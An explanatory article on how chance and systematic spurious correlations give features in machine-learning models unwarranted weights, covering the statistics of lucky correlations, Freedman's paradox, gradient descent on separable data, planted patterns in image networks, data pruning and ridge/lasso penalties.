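# Chance Correlations in Learned Feature Weights

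## What a feature weight is and how chance gives it false support

A machine-learning model computes its output from features, which are measurable properties of an input, such as the words in a review or the activity of a gene. Each feature has a weight, a learned number that sets how much the feature changes the output. Training chooses the weights from a finite set of examples, and in any finite set some features match the outcome by chance. A model can therefore end up with a large weight on a feature unrelated to what it predicts. Statisticians described this problem in regression decades ago, and it recurs wherever there are many candidate features and few examples. People have tried to fix it with penalties on large weights, displays of what a model attends to, expert review, and constraints that encode prior knowledge. Whether any of these can work depends on why the feature matches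 the outcome.

### A small linear model

Suppose an estate agent predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, with the formula

price = 50 + 3 × (floor area in square metres) − 20 × (distance to the nearest station in kilometres)

Area and distance are the features, and 3 and −20 are their weights. A linear model with p features has the same form, ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ, where ŷ is the prediction and b a constant. To find the weights, the agent collects n past sales and measures the error of a given set of weights on them, usually as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual prices. This error is the training loss, and fitting the model means finding the constant and the weights that minimize it.

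The weights of −20 and 3 can't be compared directly to judge which feature matters more, because their sizes depend largely on the choice of units. If the agent records distance in metres instead of kilometres, the weight of −20 becomes −0.02 and every prediction stays the same. A feature's effect on the predictions depends on how much the feature varies as well as on its weight. If floor areas in the sample have a standard deviation of 25 square metres, a typical difference in area changes the predicted price by 75,000 euros. If distances have a standard deviation of half a kilometre, a typical difference in distance changes it by 10,000 euros. Analysts who want to compare weights therefore standardise the features first, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

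When a feature and the outcome are both standardised, their sample correlation is the average of their products across the n rows. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero when the two columns show no linear relation in that sample.

The agent now adds a third feature, the last digit of each flat's listing number. Across all the flats in the city, the digit has no relation to price, so it is an irrelevant feature. In a sample of 100 sales, though, its correlation with price will almost never be exactly zero. If the other features don't fully account for that correlation, giving the digit a non-zero weight can slightly lower the training loss.

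### Chance and systematic correlations

The listing digit shows a chance correlation, which is a match between feature and outcome that exists only in the sample drawn and disappears in fresh data from the same source. A systematic spurious correlation holds throughout the data source but fails elsewhere, because the feature does not determine the outcome. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates the difference with the moon. In one sample, the phase of the moon correlates with air pollution because of sampling error, and the correlation disappears in a new sample. The range of the tide also correlates with the brightness of the night, but this correlation reappears in a new sample because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither affects the other, yet someone with only a light meter could predict the tides fairly well until a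 month of cloud or new street lamps broke the link.

The standard example from image recognition works the same way. Photographers mostly find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs can reach high accuracy by using the background colour, but it then labels a cow on sand as a camel. The animal's shape is a core feature because it determines the right label and stays predictive when the scenery changes. Bell and Wang also discuss a medical case, in which a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, and the position helped to predict how common the disease was.

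Developers usually check a model on held-out data, examples from the same source that they keep out of training. Fan, Guo and Hao (2010) explain why this helps detect chance correlations in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, using a data set split at random into two halves. An irrelevant feature may correlate strongly with the outcome in one half, but the other half is independent, so the probability that the same feature also correlates strongly there is small. The weight it received in the first half then only adds error, and the model does worse on the held-out half than it did in training. The fall in accuracy does not identify the feature responsible. The check also becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing among models by their held-out scores, because they may select models that match the held-out data by chance.

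Testing the cow classifier on held-out photographs from the same collection doesn't reveal that it relies on the background. Those photographs also show cows on grass, so the background predicts the label as well as it did in training. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes such errors as undetected by standard validation techniques. The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. Only data from another source, such as photographs of cows on beaches or X-rays from a fourth hospital, can reveal this kind of error.

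### Two literatures, one phrase

Both kinds of match are called "spurious correlation", which causes confusion. In statistics the phrase covers any correlation without a causal link, whether it comes from coincidence or a third variable. Statisticians who work on data with very many features often use it only for coincidence. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2014) use it for features that have no relation to the outcome but still show high sample correlations. They call real correlations that nobody intended or expected "incidental endogeneity". They compare spurious correlation to finding two strangers who look alike, and incidental endogeneity to running into an acquaintance.

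Machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious correlation" to mean the systematic kind. The broadest recent survey is *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a training set of inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ and gives each example a spurious attribute aᵢ, such as a grassy background, that is "non-predictive" of the label. It then defines a spurious correlation, written ⟨y, a⟩, as an association between a label and an attribute that can also occur with other labels. A model that predicts "cow" from grass therefore fails on images of other things on grass. "Non-predictive" is an odd term, since the attribute predicts the label very well in the training set, but the rest of the survey makes clearer that these correlations count as spurious because they tend to change when the real-world distribution of the data shifts. The survey does list sampling noise as a cause,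 after selection bias, the tendency of networks to prefer simple patterns, and imbalance between groups.

A stricter definition of spurious correlation excludes chance. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits each input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, while the distribution of the spurious part differs. A chance correlation cannot meet this condition, because the training and test data come from one distribution and only the particular sample is misleading. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise treats the problem as one of confounding signals and systematic bias. Bell and Wang, who began with a close reading of 65 papers, found very few that relied on a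 formal causal definition. Most authors judged a correlation by its practical effects, for instance whether it carried over to unseen data or a human would have used it.

Methods that "mitigate spurious correlations" in machine-learning papers have usually been tested on correlations that are really present in thousands of examples, such as grass behind cows. Those tests are weak evidence that the methods would work on a correlation that arose by chance, such as one with the last digit of a listing number.

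### How large a lucky correlation can get

The sample correlation between a feature and an outcome is the average of n products of their standardized values. If the feature is irrelevant, so that it is independent of the outcome, each product has mean zero and variance of about one. The positive and negative products mostly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred examples and 0.01 for ten thousand. *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models* (Gong, Zhang and Liu, 2017) shows that when the feature and outcome are both normally distributed, the squared correlation has exactly a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. Its mean is 1/(n − 1), close to the 1/n implied by the approximate standard deviation.

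With p features, the luckiest one matters most. Multiply each correlation by √n and it behaves roughly like a draw from the standard normal distribution. Such a draw lands further than z from zero with a probability that shrinks approximately as e^(−z²/2). Among p independent features, the expected number beyond z is then about p × e^(−z²/2), and this falls to one when z² = 2 ln p. Dividing z by √n turns it back into a correlation:

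largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

Fan, Guo and Hao prove that this is the leading term when ln p is small compared with √n. For 1,000 irrelevant features, the term is about 0.37 with 100 examples and 0.037 with 10,000. The table lists these values beside the typical correlation of a single feature.

| Irrelevant features (p) | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard deviation, 1/√n) | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
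| 100 | 0.30 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.053 |

The formula slightly overestimates the typical maximum. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a finer limit that subtracts ln(ln p) from 2 ln p. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, this lowers the typical maximum to about 0.34. The maximum varies from sample to sample, and by the same limit law it exceeds 0.4 in roughly one sample out of twenty. Fan, Guo and Hao give a cruder guarantee that does not depend on n or p being very large. For normally distributed data, it implies that the maximum in this case exceeds 0.17 with probability above 95 per cent.

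Real features are seldom independent of one another or normally distributed. Dependence seems to have little effect. When Fan, Shao and Zhou simulated 1,000 features, half of which correlated with each other at 0.8, the distribution of the maximum did not change very much. Heavy tails are a bigger problem. Fan, Shao and Zhou note that the largest correlation is sensitive to features that occasionally take extreme values, and for such data the formula is a rough guide at best. The formula also fails when n stays fixed and p keeps growing. The true maximum then approaches 1, as Gong and colleagues point out, but the formula's value passes 1 and keeps rising.

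### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman published a simulation in which he filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers. He treated one column as the outcome and fitted a linear model to it with the other 50 as features, so every feature was irrelevant. He also worked out that as the number of rows n and the number of features p grow with p/n held constant, the model's R², the share of the outcome's variance that it accounts for in the training sample, tends to p/n. The number of features that pass a significance test at level α tends to α times p.

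One irrelevant feature accounts on average for 1/(n − 1) of the variance, by the Beta distribution above, and p of them account for about p times as much. A test at the 5 per cent level passes 5 per cent of irrelevant features by definition. A simulation on the statistics website freerangestats.info (2024), with 100 random features and 1,000 observations, produced six "significant" weights, compared with an expected five.

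A careful analyst would not be misled at this stage, because the F statistic, which tests all the features jointly, tends to 1, the value that noise produces. The paradox arises when the analyst drops the features that look weak and refits the rest on the same data. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated the experiment 1,000 times with 100 rows and 50 features; Freedman had run it ten times. The first fit had an average R² of 0.50, as the limit predicts, and an average p-value of 0.50 for the joint test. Alexej then kept only the features with individual p-values below 0.25, about a quarter of them, and refitted. The average R² fell to 0.31, but the F statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28 and the average p-value dropped to 0.011. Twelve or thirteen irrelevant features chosen at random would have reached an R² of about 0.125. The rest of the 0.31 comes from choosing the features after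 looking at the data, which the second test does not account for. Freedman warned that uncritical use of standard methods gives models that "appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

Chance correlations also distort the individual weights. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, generated data with 40 observations and 20 irrelevant features, whose true weights were all zero. They applied stepwise selection, which adds and drops features one at a time according to significance tests. The estimated weights of the selected features formed two humps, one on either side of zero, with none at zero, because the procedure does not keep features whose estimates are near zero. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 41.9 per cent of the time.

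They also tried one feature with a real but weak effect, a true weight of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept it, its estimated weight averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. Chance can therefore inflate a feature's weight even when its effect is real. They attribute this to picking a single best model from a small sample, and regard stepwise selection as just one convenient example of this practice.

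The limit of α times p holds for a model fitted once with all its features. Freedman (a different Freedman), Pee and Midthune found in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression* (1992) that the false positive rate under stepwise selection can be very different from α. They considered this a practical concern at about one feature for every four observations, and found the problem worse in logistic regression, which predicts categories, than in linear regression.

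### Why more features are worse than they look

The largest chance correlation grows slowly as candidate features are added. Going from a thousand features to a million raises it by a factor of only √2. To hold it at 0.1, an analyst needs about 1,400 examples with a thousand features and about 2,800 with a million.

But a model uses more than the one feature with the strongest chance correlation. The number of irrelevant features whose correlations exceed any fixed threshold grows in proportion to p. So does the R² that the irrelevant features reach together, until p gets near n and the model can fit the training outcomes exactly. Fan, Shao and Zhou show that, for independent features, n times the squared correlation of the best s features together is approximately what you get by drawing p standard normal values, squaring them, and adding the s largest. With 1,000 features and 100 examples,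 this approximation gives a correlation of about 0.6 for the best four together, against 0.34 for the best one. The search for the best four covers about 41 billion combinations. Fan, Han and Liu ran simulations with 60 observations and up to 6,400 features, and concluded that the best four irrelevant features can be practically indistinguishable from the variable they imitate.

It is also easy to undercount the candidate features. If a model can use the product of any two measurements as a feature, 1,000 measurements add 499,500 candidates. Gene-expression studies often have tens of thousands of measurements on fewer than a hundred people, even before counting pairs.

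People also tend to judge a match by how unlikely it would be for the one feature in front of them. A given irrelevant feature shows a correlation of 0.34 or stronger in 100 examples roughly once in 1,800 samples. With 1,000 such features, about four samples in ten contain at least one match that strong. For example, in all 16 US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the result of a particular game played by Washington's football team matched whether the incumbent party kept the White House. Coin flips would match all 16 outcomes about once in 65,000 attempts, but nobody had named the game in advance, and there are an enormous number of sports results to search. A statistics bureau noticed the rule in 2000, and the rule then failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016.

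Features that correlate with the outcome by chance can also be selected ahead of features that contribute to it. Fan, Guo and Hao give the example of an outcome equal to 2X₁ + 0.3X₂ plus random noise, where all the variables have the same scale. With 50 observations and several thousand irrelevant features, it is not unusual for one of those features to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise. Its correlation with the outcome is then about 0.22, while that of X₂ is typically about 0.13. A procedure that ranks features by their correlation with the outcome will therefore select the irrelevant feature before X₂.

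## How training turns a chance match into a weight

A chance correlation does no harm until training gives the correlated feature a weight. The size of that weight depends on the loss, the other features in the model and how long training runs. A feature with a weak chance correlation can therefore end up with a much larger weight than a feature with a strong one.

### Weights made of noise

The easiest case to work out is a linear model that minimises squared error. Suppose the outcomes follow a linear rule plus noise:

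y = Zw* + ε

Z is a table with n rows and p columns that holds the feature values, y lists the n outcomes, and w* lists the true weights. The noise ε is the part of each outcome that no feature accounts for, such as a seller in a hurry. It has mean zero and variance σ². (The constant is left out to keep the algebra short.) Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the fitted weights ŵ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy, and substituting the rule for y gives

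ŵ = w* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε

The product Zᵀε measures how well each feature happens to line up with the noise in this sample, and (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ adjusts for the overlap between features. An irrelevant feature has a true weight of zero, so its fitted weight is just the second term. If the flats whose listing numbers end in 8 or 9 happened to sell to eager buyers, the last digit gets a positive weight. The weights of relevant features contain the same kind of error.

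To find the typical size of this error for one feature, predict that feature from the other p − 1 and let S be the sum of squares left over. The variance of the feature's weight is then σ²/S. If the features are independent and standard normal, S has a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of 1/S is 1/(n − p − 1). So, as long as p is less than n − 1,

variance of each fitted weight = σ²/(n − p − 1)

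Freedman's limit helps explain the denominator. By chance, the other features account for about p/n of any one feature's variance, so only about n − p of its n units of variation distinguish it from them. When p is close to n, almost none of that variation is left, and a small match with the noise is divided by a small number. The result is old. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits the error formula for this case to Leo Breiman and the same David Freedman.

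With 1,000 examples and σ = 1, the squared chance weights sum to about 0.11 for 100 features, 1.0 for 500 and 9.1 for 900. Because the features are independent and have unit variance, the chance weights add the same amount to the average squared error on fresh data. With 900 irrelevant features, the model's average squared error is about 0.1 on its training data and about 10 on fresh data, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

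### More features than examples

Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training outcomes exactly, noise included. Of these, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution (*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, 2026). *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) proves that, in two simple models, error on new data peaks when p is close to n and then falls again as p grows. If all the features are irrelevant, independent and standard normal, the squared weights of the minimum-norm solution sum on average to nσ²/(p − n − 1). The table shows both sides of the peak for 1,000 examples and σ = 1.

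| Features (p) | Sum of squared chance weights | Typical size of one weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.045 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 0.096 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.0033 |

With 10,000 features, the model reproduces every training outcome exactly, but its chance weights add only 0.11 to the error on new data. These weights are spread so thinly across the features that their contributions to a new prediction mostly cancel.

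The minimum-norm solution spreads real weights thinly too. With 10,000 features on the same scale and 1,000 examples, it recovers on average only a tenth of a core feature's true weight. To predict well, the fit needs core features that stand out from the rest, for instance by varying more. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes when a minimum-norm fit to noisy data predicts almost as well as the best possible rule. One requirement is that the directions in weight space that are unimportant for prediction far outnumber the examples.

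Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples with one core feature, which has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100,000 irrelevant features, which each have variance 0.0001. The irrelevant features have a total variance of 10 and act like a mild penalty on the core weight, which comes out at about 1,000/(1,000 + 10), or 0.99. They also fit the noise, but their weights add only about 1,000/100,000, or 0.01, to the error on fresh data when σ = 1. If each irrelevant feature has variance 0.1 instead, their total variance is 10,000, the core weight drops to about 0.09, and the model predicts badly.

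This reassurance covers only chance correlations. Grass behind cows really does predict the label in the training source, so it is not an unimportant direction. The guarantee also depends on which solution training finds. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that if training minimises a different norm, such as the sum of absolute weights, whether the guarantee holds can depend on whether the features are normally distributed. The guarantee is about average error on fresh data, so it gives no protection when someone searches for inputs that score highly, as happens with reward models.

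### A word that appears in three reviews

In the examples so far, every irrelevant feature varies a little in every row. Text is different, because most words are missing from most documents. Suppose a developer has 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and the vocabulary includes 2,000 irrelevant words that each occur in exactly three reviews. For each word, the chance that all three reviews are positive is one in eight, so about 250 of the words occur only in positive reviews and about 250 others only in negative ones.

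None of these words has an unusually high correlation with the label. A word found in three positive reviews has a correlation of 0.017, well below 0.039, the largest chance correlation that the formula gives for 2,000 features.

Logistic regression gives the probability of a positive review as 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wx))), where w is the word's weight, b is a constant, and x is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. If the word is the only feature, b is close to zero because the labels are balanced, and the three positive reviews containing the word contribute 3 ln(1 + e^(−w)) to the loss. This contribution is 2.08 at a weight of 0, 0.020 at a weight of 5 and 0.00014 at a weight of 10. It keeps falling as w grows, so without a penalty the best weight is infinite. If one of the three reviews had been negative, the best weight would have been ln 2, or about 0.69.

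This behaviour comes from the loss function. If the developer codes the labels as +1 and −1 and minimises squared error instead, the word's weight stops near 1, because a larger weight would make the predictions overshoot the labels.

In a real training run, the weight's final value depends on when training stops. Under plain gradient descent on the average loss, with a step size of 1, the weight in this example takes about 9,000 steps to reach 1 and about 500,000 to reach 5. The gradient is tiny because only three reviews in 10,000 contribute to it. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps according to its recent gradients, can move a rare word's weight much faster.

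### What gradient descent does on separable data

A real classifier fits the weights of all its words at once. Its training data are linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, which is usually the case when there are more features than examples. Multiplying such weights by a constant greater than one makes every prediction more confident and lowers the logistic loss, so training can keep enlarging the whole set, as it does the weight of the rare word.

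Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weight vector, which determines the predicted classes, does settle down. It converges to the max-margin solution, which leaves the largest possible gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, this is the direction of the smallest weight vector that satisfies

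yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Late in training, the loss on an example is close to e^(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ)), so almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors. The final direction is a weighted sum of them, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0 for every example and αᵢ = 0 for those farther from the boundary.

Because the weights are this sum, a lucky word keeps its weight only if it occurs in a review that is a support vector. Suppose the word occurs in three positive reviews that are full of words like "superb". Those other words place the reviews far from the boundary, so none of the three is a support vector, and the lucky word's weight shrinks to zero. If one of the three is instead a grudging review that reads like a negative one, it will probably be a support vector, and the lucky word will receive part of the weight needed to classify it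 correctly.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. The distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can be worthwhile even while the loss on held-out data rises. The loss can rise without more mistakes, because a model with a longer weight vector assigns higher confidence to its existing mistakes. Their main theorem covers linear models and plain gradient descent, and they note that training with Adam approaches a different solution.

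### Memorised exceptions

A model can use a systematic spurious correlation to fit most training examples and chance correlations with irrelevant features to fit the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature that agrees with the label in most examples, and a large number of irrelevant noise features. With so many noise features, their values in any two examples are nearly uncorrelated. The model can therefore correct its output on one training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise values to the weights on those features, which hardly changes its output on any other example. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising the example.

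Memorising lengthens the weight vector, and the max-margin solution is the shortest vector that classifies every training example with the required margin. The solution therefore depends on how many examples each strategy leaves to memorise. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the exceptions, such as the cows on sand, while one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples.

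One of their simulations, with somewhat different features, had 3,000 training examples, of which 300 were exceptions. The core features were so noisy that a rule averaging them would mislabel about 16 per cent of the examples, or roughly 480. The spurious features almost perfectly revealed a cue that was wrong only for the 300 exceptions, so a model that relied on the cue had less to memorise. In the worst-affected group, the largest models got about 55 per cent of new examples wrong, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best small model. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise, the largest models did best on that measure too.

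The same pattern appeared with photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with being female, and the model has to predict hair colour. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on its worst group. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their error rate on blond men, their worst group, exceeded 60 per cent, even though average error fell as the networks grew.

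These comparisons all gave extra weight to the rarer groups during training. Without this reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also notes that the harm from larger models had been shown under such reweighting. Reweighting has little effect on a large model because the max-margin conditions are the same for every example, whatever its weight in the loss. Discarding examples from the common groups does change the solution, since it leaves fewer examples that a model relying on core features would have to memorise. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4 per cent of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent.

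*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that relying on the systematic cue can lower the test loss on fresh data from the same source. The weights that memorised the exceptions do not help with new exceptions, because new examples have different noise.

Networks can also learn a systematic cue first for reasons unrelated to memorising. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input agrees with the label in most examples. Each training step uses new samples, so chance matches don't accumulate. The weight on the third input still grows exponentially at first and then hinders learning of the true rule. The proof assumes that the share of examples where the third input disagrees with the label approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte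 and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the cue.

### Planted patterns in neural networks

The linear model in the rare-word example had three chance matches to learn from, but neural networks can react to even fewer. In one case, a face-recognition training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier gave every image with a pink background a higher probability of being Tony Blair. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) cite this case in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* and set out to measure the effect by planting their own patterns.

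The researchers used three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion), and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10). Each has 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added one fixed pattern to some of its training images. Some patterns were small shapes in a corner, some were random noise spread over the whole image, and one resembled the digit one. The number of altered images ranged from none to several thousand.

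To measure what a network had learned, the researchers added the pattern to test images and calculated a "spurious score", the share of images for which the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of altered training images went from zero to three, on all three data sets and for both target classes they tried. In some cases a single altered image among 60,000 was enough. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but accuracy on images from other classes with the pattern added fell noticeably once the training set contained somewhere between 10 and 100 altered images.

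Yang and colleagues also plotted the largest weight leading from each pixel into the first hidden layer of a simple network trained on the digits. With no altered images, the pixels in the top left corner had little importance, but the weights from this patterned corner grew steadily larger with 10, 100 and 2,000 altered images. Digits rarely reach the corners, so, as with a rare word, almost no other examples counteract the match.

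Larger patterns had more effect. The correlation between a pattern's size, measured as the distance between an image with the pattern and the same image without it, and its average spurious score was between 0.84 and 0.98 on the three data sets. That fits the tendency toward short weight vectors, since small weights are enough for a large pattern to change the output. The number of parameters didn't predict vulnerability, contrary to what Sagawa and colleagues had found for systematic cues. For example, a convolutional network with 312,000 parameters was less affected than a plain network with 204,000. Adam made networks slightly more susceptible than ordinary stochastic gradient descent did.

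Yang and colleagues also analyzed a linear version of the problem. If the pattern is strong compared with the noise in the same pixels, its effect rises steeply as soon as any training examples contain it, then levels off. Their equations imply that the pattern gets no weight if the core features predict the label without noise and there is no penalty.

A ridge penalty and random noise added to the training images both lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy at the right strength, but neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, did not help without reducing accuracy. Deleting the altered images after training and then making 70 more passes through the remaining data left the spurious scores about the same. This is probably because the remaining images don't contain the pattern, so training on them does little to change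 the weights that respond to it.

Because the patterns were planted, the experiments show how networks respond to a match, not how often such matches arise by luck. The rare-word calculation suggests that they are common when there are many rare features. Yang and colleagues ran one test with natural features, using a ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on a large photograph collection. They created the match here too, by choosing training images in which a setting such as autumn or dim light appeared with only one kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network assign significantly more test images with that setting to that object. All the experiments were on image classification, and Yang and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other tasks. The largest network had about 134 million parameters, which is small compared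 with current language models.

### Removing the examples that teach the cue

If a few examples create the weight, a developer might remove them before training. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that the effect of a cue depends heavily on which examples contain it. They ranked the original images from one CIFAR-10 class by the network's error on them early in training, then drew a line through 100 of them, or 0.2 per cent of the training set. They tested the network on images from another class with the same line. When the line was on the 100 easiest training images, the network learned to use it in the first few passes but later stopped, and it misclassified almost none of the test images. When the line was on the 100 hardest, the network assigned nearly all of the test images to the wrong class.

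Given the max-margin sum, we would expect something similar in a linear model. Easy examples end up far from the boundary and stop contributing to the weights, while hard ones keep contributing. The model finally classifies the hard examples correctly by using the extra cue.

Mulchandani and Kim then used CelebA to train a gender classifier in which a tenth of the men, and none of the women, wore glasses. Removing a small share of the men with glasses, those whose other features were hardest to classify, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97 per cent of the easiest ones did not improve it. They also removed the hardest examples from each class, without knowing who wore glasses, and got a similar benefit. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says developers can use the technique without knowing which correlation a model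 relies on.

That is true of weak cues, but for strong ones Mulchandani and Kim needed labels showing which examples contained the cue. A strong cue makes difficult examples look easy, so the hardest examples are mostly the ones without it, which are the ones worth keeping. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show this with photographs of birds, where removing the background significantly changes a bird's difficulty score. They therefore compute separate scores for the cue and the core features.

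With cue labels, pruning raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 74.8 to 90.9 per cent. On a language task, pruning raised it from 65.9 to 75.9 per cent, though an older method reached 77.7. Such rankings need some caution, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, report that existing algorithms that prune for other purposes can produce highly biased classifiers.

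These pruning experiments used planted or systematic cues. For chance correlations, the least-squares formula suggests that pruning can help or hurt, depending on the number of features. If a developer with 1,000 examples could see the noise in each outcome and removed the 50 with the most noise, the noise variance would fall by about a quarter, assuming the noise is normally distributed. With 100 features, the sum of squared chance weights would then fall from 0.11 to 0.09. With 900 features, it would rise from 9.1 to about 14, because removing 50 examples halves the already small gap between n and p.

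## Penalties that shrink weights

Regularisation is a more common remedy than pruning the training data. It is any change to training that discourages large or numerous weights, usually a penalty added to the loss. Penalties work well against many chance correlations, because the weights learned from such correlations tend to rest on little evidence. But penalties can also increase a model's reliance on a systematic spurious correlation.

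### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

and the lasso chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and when λ is zero, both methods reduce to least squares. Neither method normally penalises the constant term. The ridge penalty is also called L2 regularisation. It is closely related to weight decay, a standard setting in neural-network training.

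If the features are uncorrelated in the sample, each weight has a simple formula. Suppose a feature has mean zero and variance s², and least squares would give it the weight ŵ. Then

ridge weight = ŵ × s²/(s² + λ/n)

The lasso instead moves ŵ towards zero by λ/(ns²) and stops if it reaches zero.

Ridge and the lasso both shrink a weight most when ns² is small, which happens when the feature barely varies or there are few examples. Chance errors are also largest then, because the noise in ŵ has a typical size of σ/(s√n). A feature that varies a tenth as much as another therefore has chance weights ten times as large. When features have equal variance, ridge reduces every weight by the same proportion, so a chance weight of 0.03 and a real weight of 3 might each lose a tenth. The lasso instead subtracts the same amount from both, which can remove the chance weight and barely change the real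 one.

When features are correlated, ridge acts on combinations of them. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows this using principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features ordered by how much they vary. The less a component varies, the more ridge shrinks it. When there are nearly as many features as examples, some components hardly vary, and these produce most of the large chance weights described earlier. With 1,000 examples, 900 irrelevant features and a noise variance of 1, a penalty of λ = 100 reduces the sum of the squared chance weights from 9.1 to about 1.1.

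The same thing happens with linear probes, which are linear models that predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activations. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used 8,000 prompts to fit probes that predict a person's birth year from 4,096 activations in the language model Llama-2-7B. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, about what sampling noise would produce. They then held out a fifth of the prompts and measured average squared error, with birth years scaled to a variance of 1. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

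Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the language model uses what the probes had found. They took the activations for one person, replaced the component along the probe's direction with another person's value, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. This left the error unchanged with the unpenalised probe but reduced it by about half with the ridge probe. However, they had used this same test to choose λ from about a dozen candidate values.

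A second experiment, on a small network, used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so the data had no sampling noise. The unpenalised probe still put over 90 per cent of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance, and changing the activations along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on the network's output.

### The rare word again

In the film-review example, a word found in three reviews, all positive, has no finite best weight under the logistic loss. Suppose the developer adds a ridge penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss summed over all reviews. Taking one word at a time, with the constant at zero, the part of the objective that involves this word is

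3 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w²

The penalized loss is smallest where λw = 3/(1 + e^w). The right side is how strongly the three reviews push the weight up. It is 1.5 at w = 0 and shrinks as w grows, while the left side increases. The two sides are equal at w = 0.88 when λ = 1 and at w = 0.14 when λ = 10.

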